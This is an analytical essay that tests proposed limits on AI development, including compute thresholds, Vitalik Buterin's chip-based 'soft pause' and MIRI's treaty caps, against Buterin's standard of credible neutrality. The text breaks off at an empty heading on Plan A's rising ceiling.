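# Credible neutrality as a test for rules that limit AI development

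## What credible neutrality means and which AI rules it is asked to judge

Credible neutrality is a standard for designing rules and institutions. A rule meets it when anyone who reads the rule, even someone who distrusts the people behind it, can see that it neither favours nor targets particular people. The idea comes from the community around Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together with no company or government in charge. Vitalik Buterin (2020), one of Ethereum's founders, gave the standard account in his essay *Credible Neutrality as a Guiding Principle*. The community still uses the term. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that looks after the project, calls itself a "credibly neutral steward" in its mandate.

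Rules that limit AI development attract the kind of suspicion that this standard addresses. Governments and researchers have proposed caps on the computing power used for a model, licences for the largest projects, inspections of data centres and an emergency halt built into chips. Critics often ask who would gain from such limits, for example the leading companies or the governments that would control the halt. It would help if an outsider could answer that question by reading the rule. But Buterin's essay does not cover AI, and few authors have explicitly tested AI limits against its requirements. The analysis of AI rules here and in the following sections is therefore mostly new, and its conclusions are not Buterin's.

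### The 2020 essay

Buterin begins with some apparent hypocrisies. People who object when a government spends 5 percent of GDP on chosen projects or industries often don't object when the same government moves far more capital by enforcing property rights. People who object when a blockchain's developers give coins to recipients of their choice often accept that billions of dollars' worth of new coins go to miners, who use computing power to add blocks of transactions to the ledger. He thinks some of this is inconsistency, but that it also reflects a sound intuition about whether a rule treats people alike or favors specific people chosen in advance.

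The essay is about mechanisms. In game theory, a mechanism is a procedure with incentives that takes in many people's choices, uses them to infer what those people value, and produces a decision. An auction turns bids into a winner and a price, and an election turns votes into an allocation of seats. Buterin also counts private property as a mechanism, whose inputs are sales and gifts and whose output is a record of who controls which object. A mechanism works well if it produces the best available decision given what people want and gives them a reason to take part honestly.

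By his definition, such a mechanism is credibly neutral if people can see from its design alone that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. His examples include the rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" (ether, Ethereum's currency) and a law that gives any invention a twenty-year monopoly. He contrasts these with a grant of 1,000 coins to Bob because the developers know that Bob has written a lot of code, and with a government committee that shares out $1 billion among people trying to cure cancer.

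Credible neutrality is separate from how good the results are. The cancer committee might do more good than the patent system, but outsiders would have to take its fairness on trust, whereas anyone can read the patent rule and see that it treats a stranger the same as a friend of the minister. Buterin concedes that even the patent system has serious difficulties with borderline cases, since somebody has to decide what qualifies as an invention.

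The word "credibly" matters as much as "neutral", because a fair rule does little good if half the people under it believe that their rivals wrote it. Blockchains, political systems and social media all depend on large numbers of strangers continuing to take part, and each of them wants to be sure that the others will not soon leave. So everyone must be able to see that the rule is fair and that everyone else can see it too, which game theorists call common knowledge. Buterin writes that the neutrality should be plain to a relatively uneducated observer, even during a hostile propaganda campaign.

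In *Proof of Stake*, a 2022 collection of his essays, Buterin connects credible neutrality with legitimacy, which he defines as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", meaning that people accept an arrangement because each expects the others to accept it. He lists fairness as one source of legitimacy, along with brute force, continuity, due process, good results and participation, so people may still accept a rule that fails the neutrality test.

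### The four rules

The essay's advice to designers amounts to four rules: no named parties, open and checkable execution, simplicity, and stability.

The first principle is that the designer writes no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. A rule that awards money to Bob by name breaks this principle, even though Buterin grants that Bob may be an excellent programmer who deserves it. Most of the information in the result should come from what participants do, not from the text of the rule. In a market, for example, nobody decrees that Charlie's widgets are useless and David's are useful. Charlie goes bankrupt because buyers desert him, and David expands.

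Open and checkable execution means that the rules are public and that outsiders can verify whether the people running the mechanism follow them. The inputs can stay private, as in a secret ballot with a public count. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so a participant can prove compliance without disclosing its records.

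Simplicity gets the longest defence. If a mechanism has fifty interacting parameters, someone who wants a particular result can probably find settings that produce it, and a reader of the text will struggle to notice. This is much harder with one or two parameters. A designer can still make such a rule favour a broad class, such as "the rich", but cannot easily tailor it to a few people.

The argument goes back to *Central Planning As Overfitting* (Buterin and Weyl, 2018), which Buterin wrote with the economist Glen Weyl. It proposed judging how "centrally planned" a scheme is by counting its knobs, the settings that its designers have to choose. A carbon tax and a cap-and-trade scheme score the same, because in each the law fixes one number, the price or the quantity, and the market sets the other. A regulation with ten thousand clauses scores far worse. A scheme with few knobs has fewer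 parts that can break and gives corrupt officials fewer settings to exploit. It is also less prone to overfitting, a statistical term for tuning something so closely to past cases that it fails on new ones. Ordinary people can understand it too. The Ethereum Foundation makes the same point about understanding in its mandate, where it denies that a protocol is "trustless" if only a small number of people can understand how it works.

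Buterin and Weyl concede that people can trust a complicated system they don't understand if it has a long record of working. Hardly any passengers understand how an airliner works, but they trust it because planes land safely day after day. Social rules can seldom be tested so often or at such a scale, so they have to earn trust by being easy to understand. An AI limit meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened can't build up a record of success, because a decade without a catastrophe would look the same whether the limit was working or pointless.

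Simplicity is not an objective quantity. Buterin and Weyl admit that a rule with one adjustable number can hold any amount of detail in that number's later decimal places. Many people also call the American electoral system simple when it is only familiar to them.

Stability, the last of the four, follows partly from simplicity, since repeated amendments make a rule more complex. It is also justified by the veil of ignorance, the idea that people write fairer rules when they do not know what position they will occupy under them. Someone drafting a rule today cannot tell who will be well placed to exploit it in ten years, but someone amending it later can see how their friends and enemies are placed and adjust the rule accordingly.

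### Efficacy, and the error of demanding perfect neutrality

Buterin acknowledges that neutrality is never total. Mining rewards favour people with good access to hardware and cheap electricity, and capitalism favours the wealthy. Any mechanism that repairs coordination failures rests on an assumption about which failures matter, and it underserves the people whose problem the designer underrated. He treats neutrality as a matter of degree and thinks the differences are large enough to argue about.

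He also asks for efficacy, meaning that a good mechanism has to solve the problem it was made for. He gives patents as an example of a rule that is clearly neutral but that many people think is terrible. He also warns against "neutrality maximalism", the view that society should not do anything it cannot do with complete neutrality. For example, a blockchain protocol can pay all miners by one formula and pay all developers nothing. This treats everyone within each group equally but leaves development underfunded while miners are well paid, and he doubts that the last 20 percent of miners contribute more than the developers do. A community that accepts only perfectly neutral mechanisms will solve only the problems that have such mechanisms, which biases it against people with other needs.

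A community may temporarily adopt an imperfectly neutral rule if it has found no better one and keeps looking. Buterin suggests safeguards for that period. A scheme based on the rule can draw on limited funds, such as transaction fees rather than newly issued coins. It can fade out unless people explicitly renew it. Or it can run on a separate layer of the system, which participants can abandon together if the scheme goes wrong.

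A neutrality maximalist would reject every cap and licence on AI because each one hurts somebody. Approving a licensing board with wide powers because the danger is great is just as easy a mistake, and probably a more tempting one for a frightened government. Effectiveness justifies an imperfectly neutral rule only while no more neutral rule would work, and that justification should have an expiry date.

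### An older list from legal philosophy

Legal philosophers had developed many of these ideas before blockchains existed. In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller (1964) gave eight requirements for governing people through rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the rules should be general, public, prospective (applying only to future conduct), coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act as the declared rules require. Fuller illustrated the list with a fable about Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) describes one of these failures, in which Rex changes the rules so often that his subjects cannot use them to guide their actions.

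| Credible neutrality | Nearest rule-of-law requirement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No named parties | Generality | Generality rules out laws aimed at individuals. The blockchain version also rules out writing an outcome into the mechanism. |
| Open and checkable execution | Publicity, and congruence between official action and declared rule | The legal requirement is that officials follow the rule. The blockchain version adds that outsiders can confirm it. |
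| Simplicity | Clarity | A clear law can be long and technical if professionals can read it reliably. Simplicity restricts the number of parameters. |
| Stability | Constancy through time | Constancy lets people plan. Stability stops drafters from aiming the rule afresh. |

Fuller's and Buterin's lists differ because Fuller was asking what makes it possible to follow a law, while Buterin asks what makes it possible to trust the people who wrote it. Buterin's four rules do not include Fuller's demands that a rule be prospective, coherent and possible to obey, though an AI limit would need to meet them. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, came closer to the veil of ignorance. He wanted general rules that target no person or situation and apply regardless of the particular effects the government expects.

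Lawyers have long argued about discretion, an official's freedom to decide a case by judgement instead of by a stated rule. Some jurists regard it as arbitrary power made to look lawful. Others reply that no modern state can do without it and that legislation can limit it. A related distinction is between rules, such as a numerical speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed. Standards suit cases where the right answer depends on circumstances, but they leave the driver to guess what an official will later think reasonable.

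Credible neutrality shares a weakness with generality in law, which is that a rule can name nobody and still fall on one group alone. Constitutions have long treated bills of attainder, laws directed at a single person or group, as an abuse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes generality as a matter of form, compatible with "invidious discrimination" in substance. A rule can therefore be neutral in its wording without being neutral in its effect, or the reverse. The mining reward, for example, is neutral in its wording but favours the owners of cheap power. Similarly, a rule for every AI model above a certain size would name no company, though its drafters might know exactly which few companies build models that large.

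Buterin's definition depends on what an observer can tell from a rule's design, so it tests the rule's wording first. His concern with hidden privilege makes the rule's effects matter too, because a sceptical observer who knows who the drafters' friends are will also look at whom the rule benefits.

### The AI rules in question

Many of the proposed limits refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. A common way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

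A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies. For example, a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP might have to report to the authorities, or might have to stop. The legal think tank LawAI discussed these thresholds in its comments on a draft report by a Californian working group on AI policy. For now, it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on who the developer is, because compute thresholds are clear, measurable and verifiable. It also expects any specific number to become outdated.

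A capability threshold takes effect when testers find that a model can do a specified task, such as give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It is closer to the "reasonable speed" end of the scale because somebody has to design the test and judge the result. Under a licensing regime, an authority must approve a training run, release or export beforehand. An inspection regime lets outsiders check chips, data centres or records to see whether developers comply. The most drastic idea is an emergency halt. This category includes Buterin's own later "soft pause", which Jaupi's *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* describes as a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing.

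These are more like parts of one system than competing options. A licensing law needs a threshold to determine who must apply, and the threshold needs inspections because dishonest developers could otherwise evade it.

### What carries over from mechanisms to limits

Buterin's 2020 essay describes mechanisms that turn people's choices into a decision nobody fixed in advance, whereas an AI limit decides in advance that something is forbidden. The mismatch is worst for his first rule, which in its original wording bars specific outcomes as well as specific people. A limit such as "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" deliberately specifies an outcome. Read strictly, the rule would therefore rule out every limit regardless of its details, including speed limits and fishing quotas. The usable version bars only specific people, hence the name "no named parties".

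Still, neutral mechanisms can include prohibitions and caps. Private property, the essay's model of a neutral mechanism, consists largely of prohibitions, since nobody may use an object without its owner's permission. Buterin and Weyl also write approvingly of the cap that some blockchains place on the number of transactions in a block. They treat it like a fixed transaction fee, since in both cases the protocol sets one number and users settle the rest. A compute threshold can similarly set one number that binds whoever starts a large enough training run. However, a flat ceiling on compute leaves participants less to decide, because they can't bid for the right to exceed it the way users can bid for space in a full block.

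The case for simplicity applies well to AI rules, and part of it can be stated exactly. Buterin and Weyl borrow a measure from machine learning called VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of cases for which a rule's parameters can be set to produce any pattern of outcomes. A low VC dimension leaves the drafter little room to target particular developers. Suppose a law binds every developer whose largest training run uses at least *t* FLOP, and two developers have runs of size *a* and *b*, with *a* smaller than *b*. The drafter can bind neither (*t* > *b*), only the larger (*a* < *t* ≤ *b*) or both (*t* ≤ *a*). No choice of *t* binds the smaller developer and spares the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

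A rule could add a revenue threshold and bind only developers who reach both thresholds. If the developer with less compute has more revenue, the drafter can now bind that developer alone, which was impossible with the compute threshold alone. All four patterns are then possible, so the VC dimension rises to 2. Each further criterion of this kind can raise it by one, which gives the drafter more control over which developers the rule binds.

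Even in this example, where the rule has only one parameter, a drafter can set *t* just above a friend's compute and just below a rival's. Buterin's claim that having few parameters makes narrow targeting difficult holds for large populations, where any threshold has thousands of people on either side. But if only a few companies train models near the threshold, a rule written for a broad class can cover the same companies as a list of names.

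Of the ideas behind credible neutrality, common knowledge transfers best to AI rules. A developer or government that stops at a limit while a rival secretly continues makes a sacrifice and gets little safety in return. Each party therefore needs to know that the others are complying, and to know that the others know it. The essay raises a similar concern about participants abandoning a mechanism, but the stakes are higher with AI. It is therefore more important that the parties can check whether a rule is being followed. This is harder to do for a data centre than for a public blockchain, whose workings anyone can inspect by running the software.

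The expiry date, one of the safeguards for imperfect rules, transfers easily to AI limits, but the option to leave does not. Participants who dislike a blockchain's funding scheme can leave together for another system, and that possibility restrains whoever runs the scheme. A limit on dangerous AI would be ineffective if developers could leave it at will. People under an AI limit therefore lose one of the protections that made imperfect neutrality tolerable in Buterin's account, which is a reason to hold the limit's wording and checks to a higher standard than he applies to a mining reward.

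## The case for a halt that binds every large computer at once

Five years after his essay on credible neutrality, Buterin proposed a limit on AI. His "soft pause" would let international bodies shut down most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two if a catastrophe looked close. Although Buterin wants control of powerful technology spread widely rather than given to a central authority, he accepts this worldwide off switch because it could only stop all large computers at once, including those of the governments that agreed to it.

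The plan comes from Buterin's essay *d/acc* (2025). The title is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. Buterin generally distrusts slowdowns, because whoever cheats on one gets ahead. But AI safety researchers objected that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligent AI might be only about six years away. Buterin took this criticism seriously and asked what regulation he would support if they were right.

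### Two complaints about ordinary regulation

The main American proposal of 2024 was SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt by further training). Their developers would have had to run safety tests before release, and would have been liable for harm if they took too little care. Buterin disagreed with the many critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, since the cost thresholds spared all but the most powerful models. But he did criticize the bill as "overfitted" to its moment. By the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, and the costs of newer models were shifting from training to inference, the computing a model does to answer a question.

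Buterin and Weyl earlier blamed overfitting on rules with too many adjustable settings. But the scope of SB 1047 depended on only two numbers, and it aged badly within a year. Having few settings makes it hard to aim a rule at particular people, but doesn't ensure that the rule measures something that will matter later.

The other complaint is that governments by default exempt their own armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules, even though Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. According to MEXC's *Can 'AI safety' be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026), he returned to this in March 2026, warning that safety rules become fragile if they exempt national security bodies, and that letting a leading company define safety produces rules "crafted by the strongest".

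Buterin's first choice was liability, which lets people sue over harm that AI does to them. He would place much of it on users, because they decide how to use an AI, and some on the companies that develop or deploy models, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and does harm with it, which would give everyone a reason to secure their systems. Liability is too general to overfit, but Buterin admits that it doesn't cover militaries. He would turn to the soft pause only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

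### How the soft pause works

The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work, so even a short delay could be very valuable.

Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into all industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices such as laptops and phones. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military affiliation. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. If any one body withholds its signature, the hardware shuts down when the current week's signatures expire.

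The signatures would be device-independent: they wouldn't refer to any particular machine. Each body might sign only the date of the week, and the same three signatures would then unlock a company's data centre in Texas, another in Shenzhen and an army's supercomputer. Buterin contrasts this with a law that orders a shutdown, to which legislators can easily add exemptions.

However, a signature that works on every machine helps only those who have a copy of it. The three bodies could stop publishing their signatures and quietly pass them to a friendly army. Buterin mentions an optional feature that would prevent this. The trusted chip could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone can copy them. No machine could then run on a signature that the rest of the world didn't have. Only this feature makes the halt reliably all-or-nothing, so a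 neutral version of the scheme should make it compulsory.

Inspectors could visit sites at random to check that the chips were in place. Developers would lose little before an emergency, though they would have to connect their hardware to the internet once a week. Buterin counts this annoyance as an advantage because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to consumer devices.

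### Why not stop building data centres, or let the careful companies win?

On 17 December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Buterin replied on X the same day, writing "slowdown gud" and welcoming a debate about how to distinguish giant clusters from consumer hardware. But he said it would be more useful than a moratorium to develop the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent at a more critical moment. Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, presented the reply as a disagreement with Sanders, though Buterin partly agreed with him. Francis reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026) that by November 2026 Buterin was backing a slowdown of the data-centre race.

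The moratorium has since become a bill. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that its sponsors, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wanted time to write strong federal rules for AI. Support for a construction ban doesn't necessarily extend to a halt on AI itself. When Axios asked about the issue for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to the bill but declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology.

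Credible neutrality is another reason to prefer the soft pause. A ban on new data centres leaves the existing ones running, so a company that finished building last year keeps its advantage while a newcomer can't build. Anyone could list the winners in advance, even though no company is named in the ban. The soft pause would stop old and new data centres alike, provided that both contained the trusted chip.

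Buterin's most recent argument is about companies that race ahead in the name of safety. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had criticised a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), in which employees who think their AI company is reckless resign and publicly explain why. Alexander wanted to keep open an alternative called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that Plan C was functionally the same as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both cases, a group concludes that it is "the good guys" and must therefore build powerful AI first.

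Vitalik Buterin bases his objection to Plan C on a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that if several companies followed the plan, each would see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they would end up racing one another. He suggested physically splitting a model's weights (its trained parameters) across several countries, so that no single organisation would control the whole model. His wider alternative, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

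The soft pause does better than Plan C by this golden-rule standard, because supporting it doesn't earn anyone an exemption. It also isn't clear that Alexander would object to it. Mowshowitz noted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and objects mainly to people who promote SURA and little else. Plan A is a proposed deal between the United States and China under which chips would eventually contain software that let either government halt them at any time. Buterin and Alexander therefore disagree mostly about what companies should do while no such deal exists.

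In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a middle course in which one company stops training and resumes if its rivals don't follow. He points out that companies would struggle to keep promises that depend on their rivals' behaviour, because the evidence about that behaviour is ambiguous. A hardware halt would remove much of this difficulty, since one missing signature would stop every company's chips.

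### Who holds the keys and when they use them

Buterin's soft pause does well on the first of his four rules, no named parties. It lists no companies and has no training threshold that a drafter could place between two rivals. Buterin didn't grade the pause by these rules himself, and in *d/acc* he uses the phrase "credible neutrality" only about funding for public goods. He contrasts the pause with export controls, which he says have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. He also rejects the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to limit its computers. If limits are necessary, Buterin thinks it better "to limit everyone on an equal footing".

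The biggest weakness is the choice of signatories. Someone has to pick the three bodies, and engineers have to build their public keys into every chip. Under the scheme these bodies are only administrators, but they would have enormous power. Buterin requires only that they be major international bodies and that at least one have no military affiliation, so the other two could both be military alliances. Countries with no influence over any of them would still lose their data centres in a halt.

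Requiring unanimity makes this choice somewhat easier. A government that distrusts two of the bodies still has some protection if it trusts the third, which can stop everyone if the others ignore a danger. A workable trio might therefore include one body that Washington trusts, one that Beijing trusts and one that smaller countries trust. Plan A instead gives the switch to the American and Chinese governments. They then don't have to trust an international body, but the rule names two countries and leaves everyone else dependent on them.

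Even with well-chosen signatories, the timing of a halt could favour someone. Suppose a leading company finishes training a model in March and its closest rival expects to finish in April. A halt at the end of March would stop both companies' chips, but only the leader would have a finished model. The leader would have little hardware to run it on during the halt, but would start ahead when the halt ended. A body with ties to the leader's government could choose that date deliberately.

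The design does little to prevent this. Buterin says the pause is for when AI near superintelligence starts to do things that risk catastrophic damage, but he doesn't say who decides whether that has happened. The chip also doesn't enforce his limit of one to two years. A single body could indefinitely refuse to sign, or threaten to refuse to win an unrelated concession. Published criteria and an automatic end date would help. For example, the chips could accept two signatures instead of three once a pause had lasted two years, so that one body could not prolong it alone.

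### Trusting the chip

The second rule, open and checkable execution, is easy to meet for the signatures. If they have to appear on a blockchain, anyone can see each week whether all three bodies have signed. The rule is hard to meet for the hardware, because an outsider can't read a chip the way a programmer reads open-source code. A manufacturer could hide a way around the check in chips for its own government's machines, and an inspector who found the chip in place might never notice.

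The cryptography also has to last as long as the hardware. In early December 2026, US government agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). If a chip can check only one kind of signature, anyone who learns to forge that kind can keep the chip running during a halt. Manufacturers could avoid this by making the chip's software updatable, but then whoever controls the updates could exempt chosen machines. It would be safer to require all three bodies to sign and publish each update, so that every machine could get the same one. The bodies would also have to replace the old signatures before anyone learned to forge them.

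The scheme's basic rule is simple. Few people could check the cryptography, but most could understand that no large AI computer runs unless three bodies have signed that week, and that the same signatures work for all of them. Deciding what counts as industrial hardware is more complicated. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reported that Buterin supports treating "super-large clusters" and consumer hardware differently, but somebody still has to define the boundary, and a manufacturer can design a chip that falls just below any boundary they choose.

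For now, consumer devices differ widely from specialised AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander notes that the H100, an advanced AI chip, costs about $40,000, so any cheaper device can't contain one. The largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models, even though it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. It calls for considering restrictions on consumer chips, or a redesign of them, if their production looks likely to reach about twice the current level. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, but an economic boom caused by AI could bring it forward.

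The soft pause is a more stable rule than SB 1047 because it doesn't depend on the cost of training and it also covers inference, which runs on the same chips. Buterin also argues that AI quality has depended heavily on available computing power across several generations of the technology, especially early in each one. A limit on hardware should therefore stay relevant longer than a limit on spending.

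### Accidental and deliberate halts

A system that needs three signatures every week will sometimes fail to get them because of a power cut, a cyberattack or a clerical mistake. If each body independently missed a weekly signature with probability 0.1 percent, all three would sign in a given week with probability 0.999³, and in all 52 weeks of a year with probability 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 0.86. The chance of at least one accidental halt in a year would therefore be about 14 percent.

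Suppose the chip needs only two of the three signatures. An accidental halt then requires at least two bodies to miss the same week. If *p* is the probability that one body misses, the weekly chance is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in a million, which is about 0.02 percent over a year. But a single body can no longer impose a pause, because the other two can keep the machines running. If those two have military ties, the civilian body has lost the veto that was presumably the reason for including it.

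This loss could matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose the danger is real but unclear, and each body independently has a 30 percent chance of withholding its signature. If all three signatures are required, the pause happens with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If two are enough, the probability falls to about 22 percent.

A grace period would avoid most of this loss and still let one body impose a pause. The chip could require all three signatures but shut down only after two failed weeks in a row. If failures in different weeks are independent, the yearly chance of an accidental halt is then about 0.05 percent.

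| Design | Chance of an accidental halt in a year | Refusals needed for a pause | Longest wait before the chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | About 14 percent | One | One week |
| Two of three | About 0.02 percent | Two | One week |
| Three of three with a grace period | About 0.05 percent | One | Two weeks |

The risks in the last two rows are probably higher than shown, because failures are often not independent. One software flaw could affect two bodies at once, and a serious outage could last longer than a week. But an accidental halt would be short if the missing body could sign late and restart the machines.

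Buterin imagines people using the pause in a "fast-paced battle" against a runaway AI, but a week's wait could be far too long. Daily signatures would shorten the wait to a day. However, if each body still missed 0.1 percent of its signatures, the chance of an accidental halt under a rule requiring all three signatures would rise to about 67 percent a year. The soft pause is better suited to a danger that people notice weeks in advance.

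### Would the halt work?

One of the most common objections to Plan A is that controlling AI chips would require an "Orwellian dystopia", and the same objection applies to the soft pause. Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax similarly, with registered factories, registered buyers and inspections, and that most people's freedom hasn't suffered. He expects chip controls to make life considerably more annoying for the industry and to raise prices by perhaps a few percent. This is a good answer to the worry about surveillance, but it doesn't address the danger of the switch itself. Whoever controls the switch could halt every large computer at once by failing to send a message, and no drug regulator has that kind of power over pharmacies.

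Evasion is another concern. BitcoinEthereumNews, in *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*, says companies might get around limits on computing power by splitting up their data centres, moving them to countries with lenient rules or building hidden supercomputers from consumer devices. Splitting or moving a data centre wouldn't defeat the soft pause, because the trusted chip stays inside the hardware. Plan A's estimates suggest that consumer devices are a weak substitute for now. The more serious risk is that a country manufactures its own AI chips without the trusted component. Preventing this would take an agreement among all the countries that can make such chips.

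The scheme would also take years to become effective, because hardware already in use has no trusted chip. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, no old hardware went out of use, and all new industrial hardware had the chip from a certain date, the scheme would cover half of all computing power after one year, 90 percent after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after about 6.6 years. Retiring old machines would speed this up. Even so, governments would have to start long before they saw any warning signs, and Buterin was writing about a world in which superintelligence might be five years away.

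Once the scheme was in place, the bodies might not dare to use it, because a halt would stop translation services and medical software along with any dangerous training run. The more the economy depended on AI, the more certain the bodies would want to be before they acted, and some warnings might never be clear enough. Companies that expected the bodies to hesitate would have little reason to be careful.

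A less drastic version could still treat every chip the same. Each weekly signature could set a single limit on the share of the week that every chip may run. A limit of 10 percent would produce Buterin's 90 percent cut while leaving some capacity for essential services. His proposal does not include this option, and operators could spend their remaining hours on the dangerous work. But the bodies would probably be more willing to reduce computing power than to cut it off, and they could tighten the limit if the danger grew.

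Buterin himself says that both liability and the soft pause "have holes in them" and are only "temporary stopgaps". He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If the price of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, the rate Alexander gives, the same money would buy only about six times as much after five years. Most of the change would therefore have to come from more efficient software, which researchers could keep improving during a pause.

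Once laptops could run dangerous AI, the halt would no longer prevent a catastrophe, but the three bodies could still shut down every data centre in the world. The scheme therefore needs an expiry date, as Buterin's 2020 essay recommended for imperfectly neutral rules. Buterin wants people to use the extra years from the halt to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. These defences would still help once the halt was no longer effective.

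## The case for equal numerical caps under a treaty

The soft pause would not restrict AI companies until an emergency. Other researchers want governments to agree on a limit now, publish it as a number in a treaty and hold every country to it. They doubt anyone would recognise the right moment for an emergency halt, because nobody can reliably predict when a new model will be dangerous.

The fullest draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit what models can do. But developers can't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so the draft limits training compute instead. Rival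 governments would also have less to argue about with a numerical limit than with words like "dangerous".

The limit has to bind everyone because a country that stops alone only gives the others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

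Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would instead let AI advance slowly under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls a long halt like MIRI's "Plan S". Lifland (2026), a member of the group, argued on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate Plan A or Plan S with China.

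Neither plan is close to adoption. By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely and saw more hope for cooperation on a few of the worst dangers. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with one of Plan A's authors, report that the team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance.

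### MIRI's fixed ceiling

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, let inspectors see its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission. The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty.

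The hardware rule measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 to fit the training limits. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster is of little use for a banned training run.

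These four numbers are easy to state, and none is specific to a company or country, but the rest of the draft is more complicated. It also restricts research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise get more capable models from the same compute. The treaty's technical body maintains the list of approved techniques and can exempt projects it considers safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even from the 10²⁴ ceiling. Developers would often have to ask an official whether their project was legal.

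The ceiling also favours whoever trained large models before it took effect. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft lets their owners keep running them, while a newcomer could not legally train a model on the same scale. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the plan's drawbacks, but the companies that already had the strongest models would keep that advantage throughout the halt. A ban on new data centres would likewise favour the companies that already have them.

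### Plan A's rising ceiling

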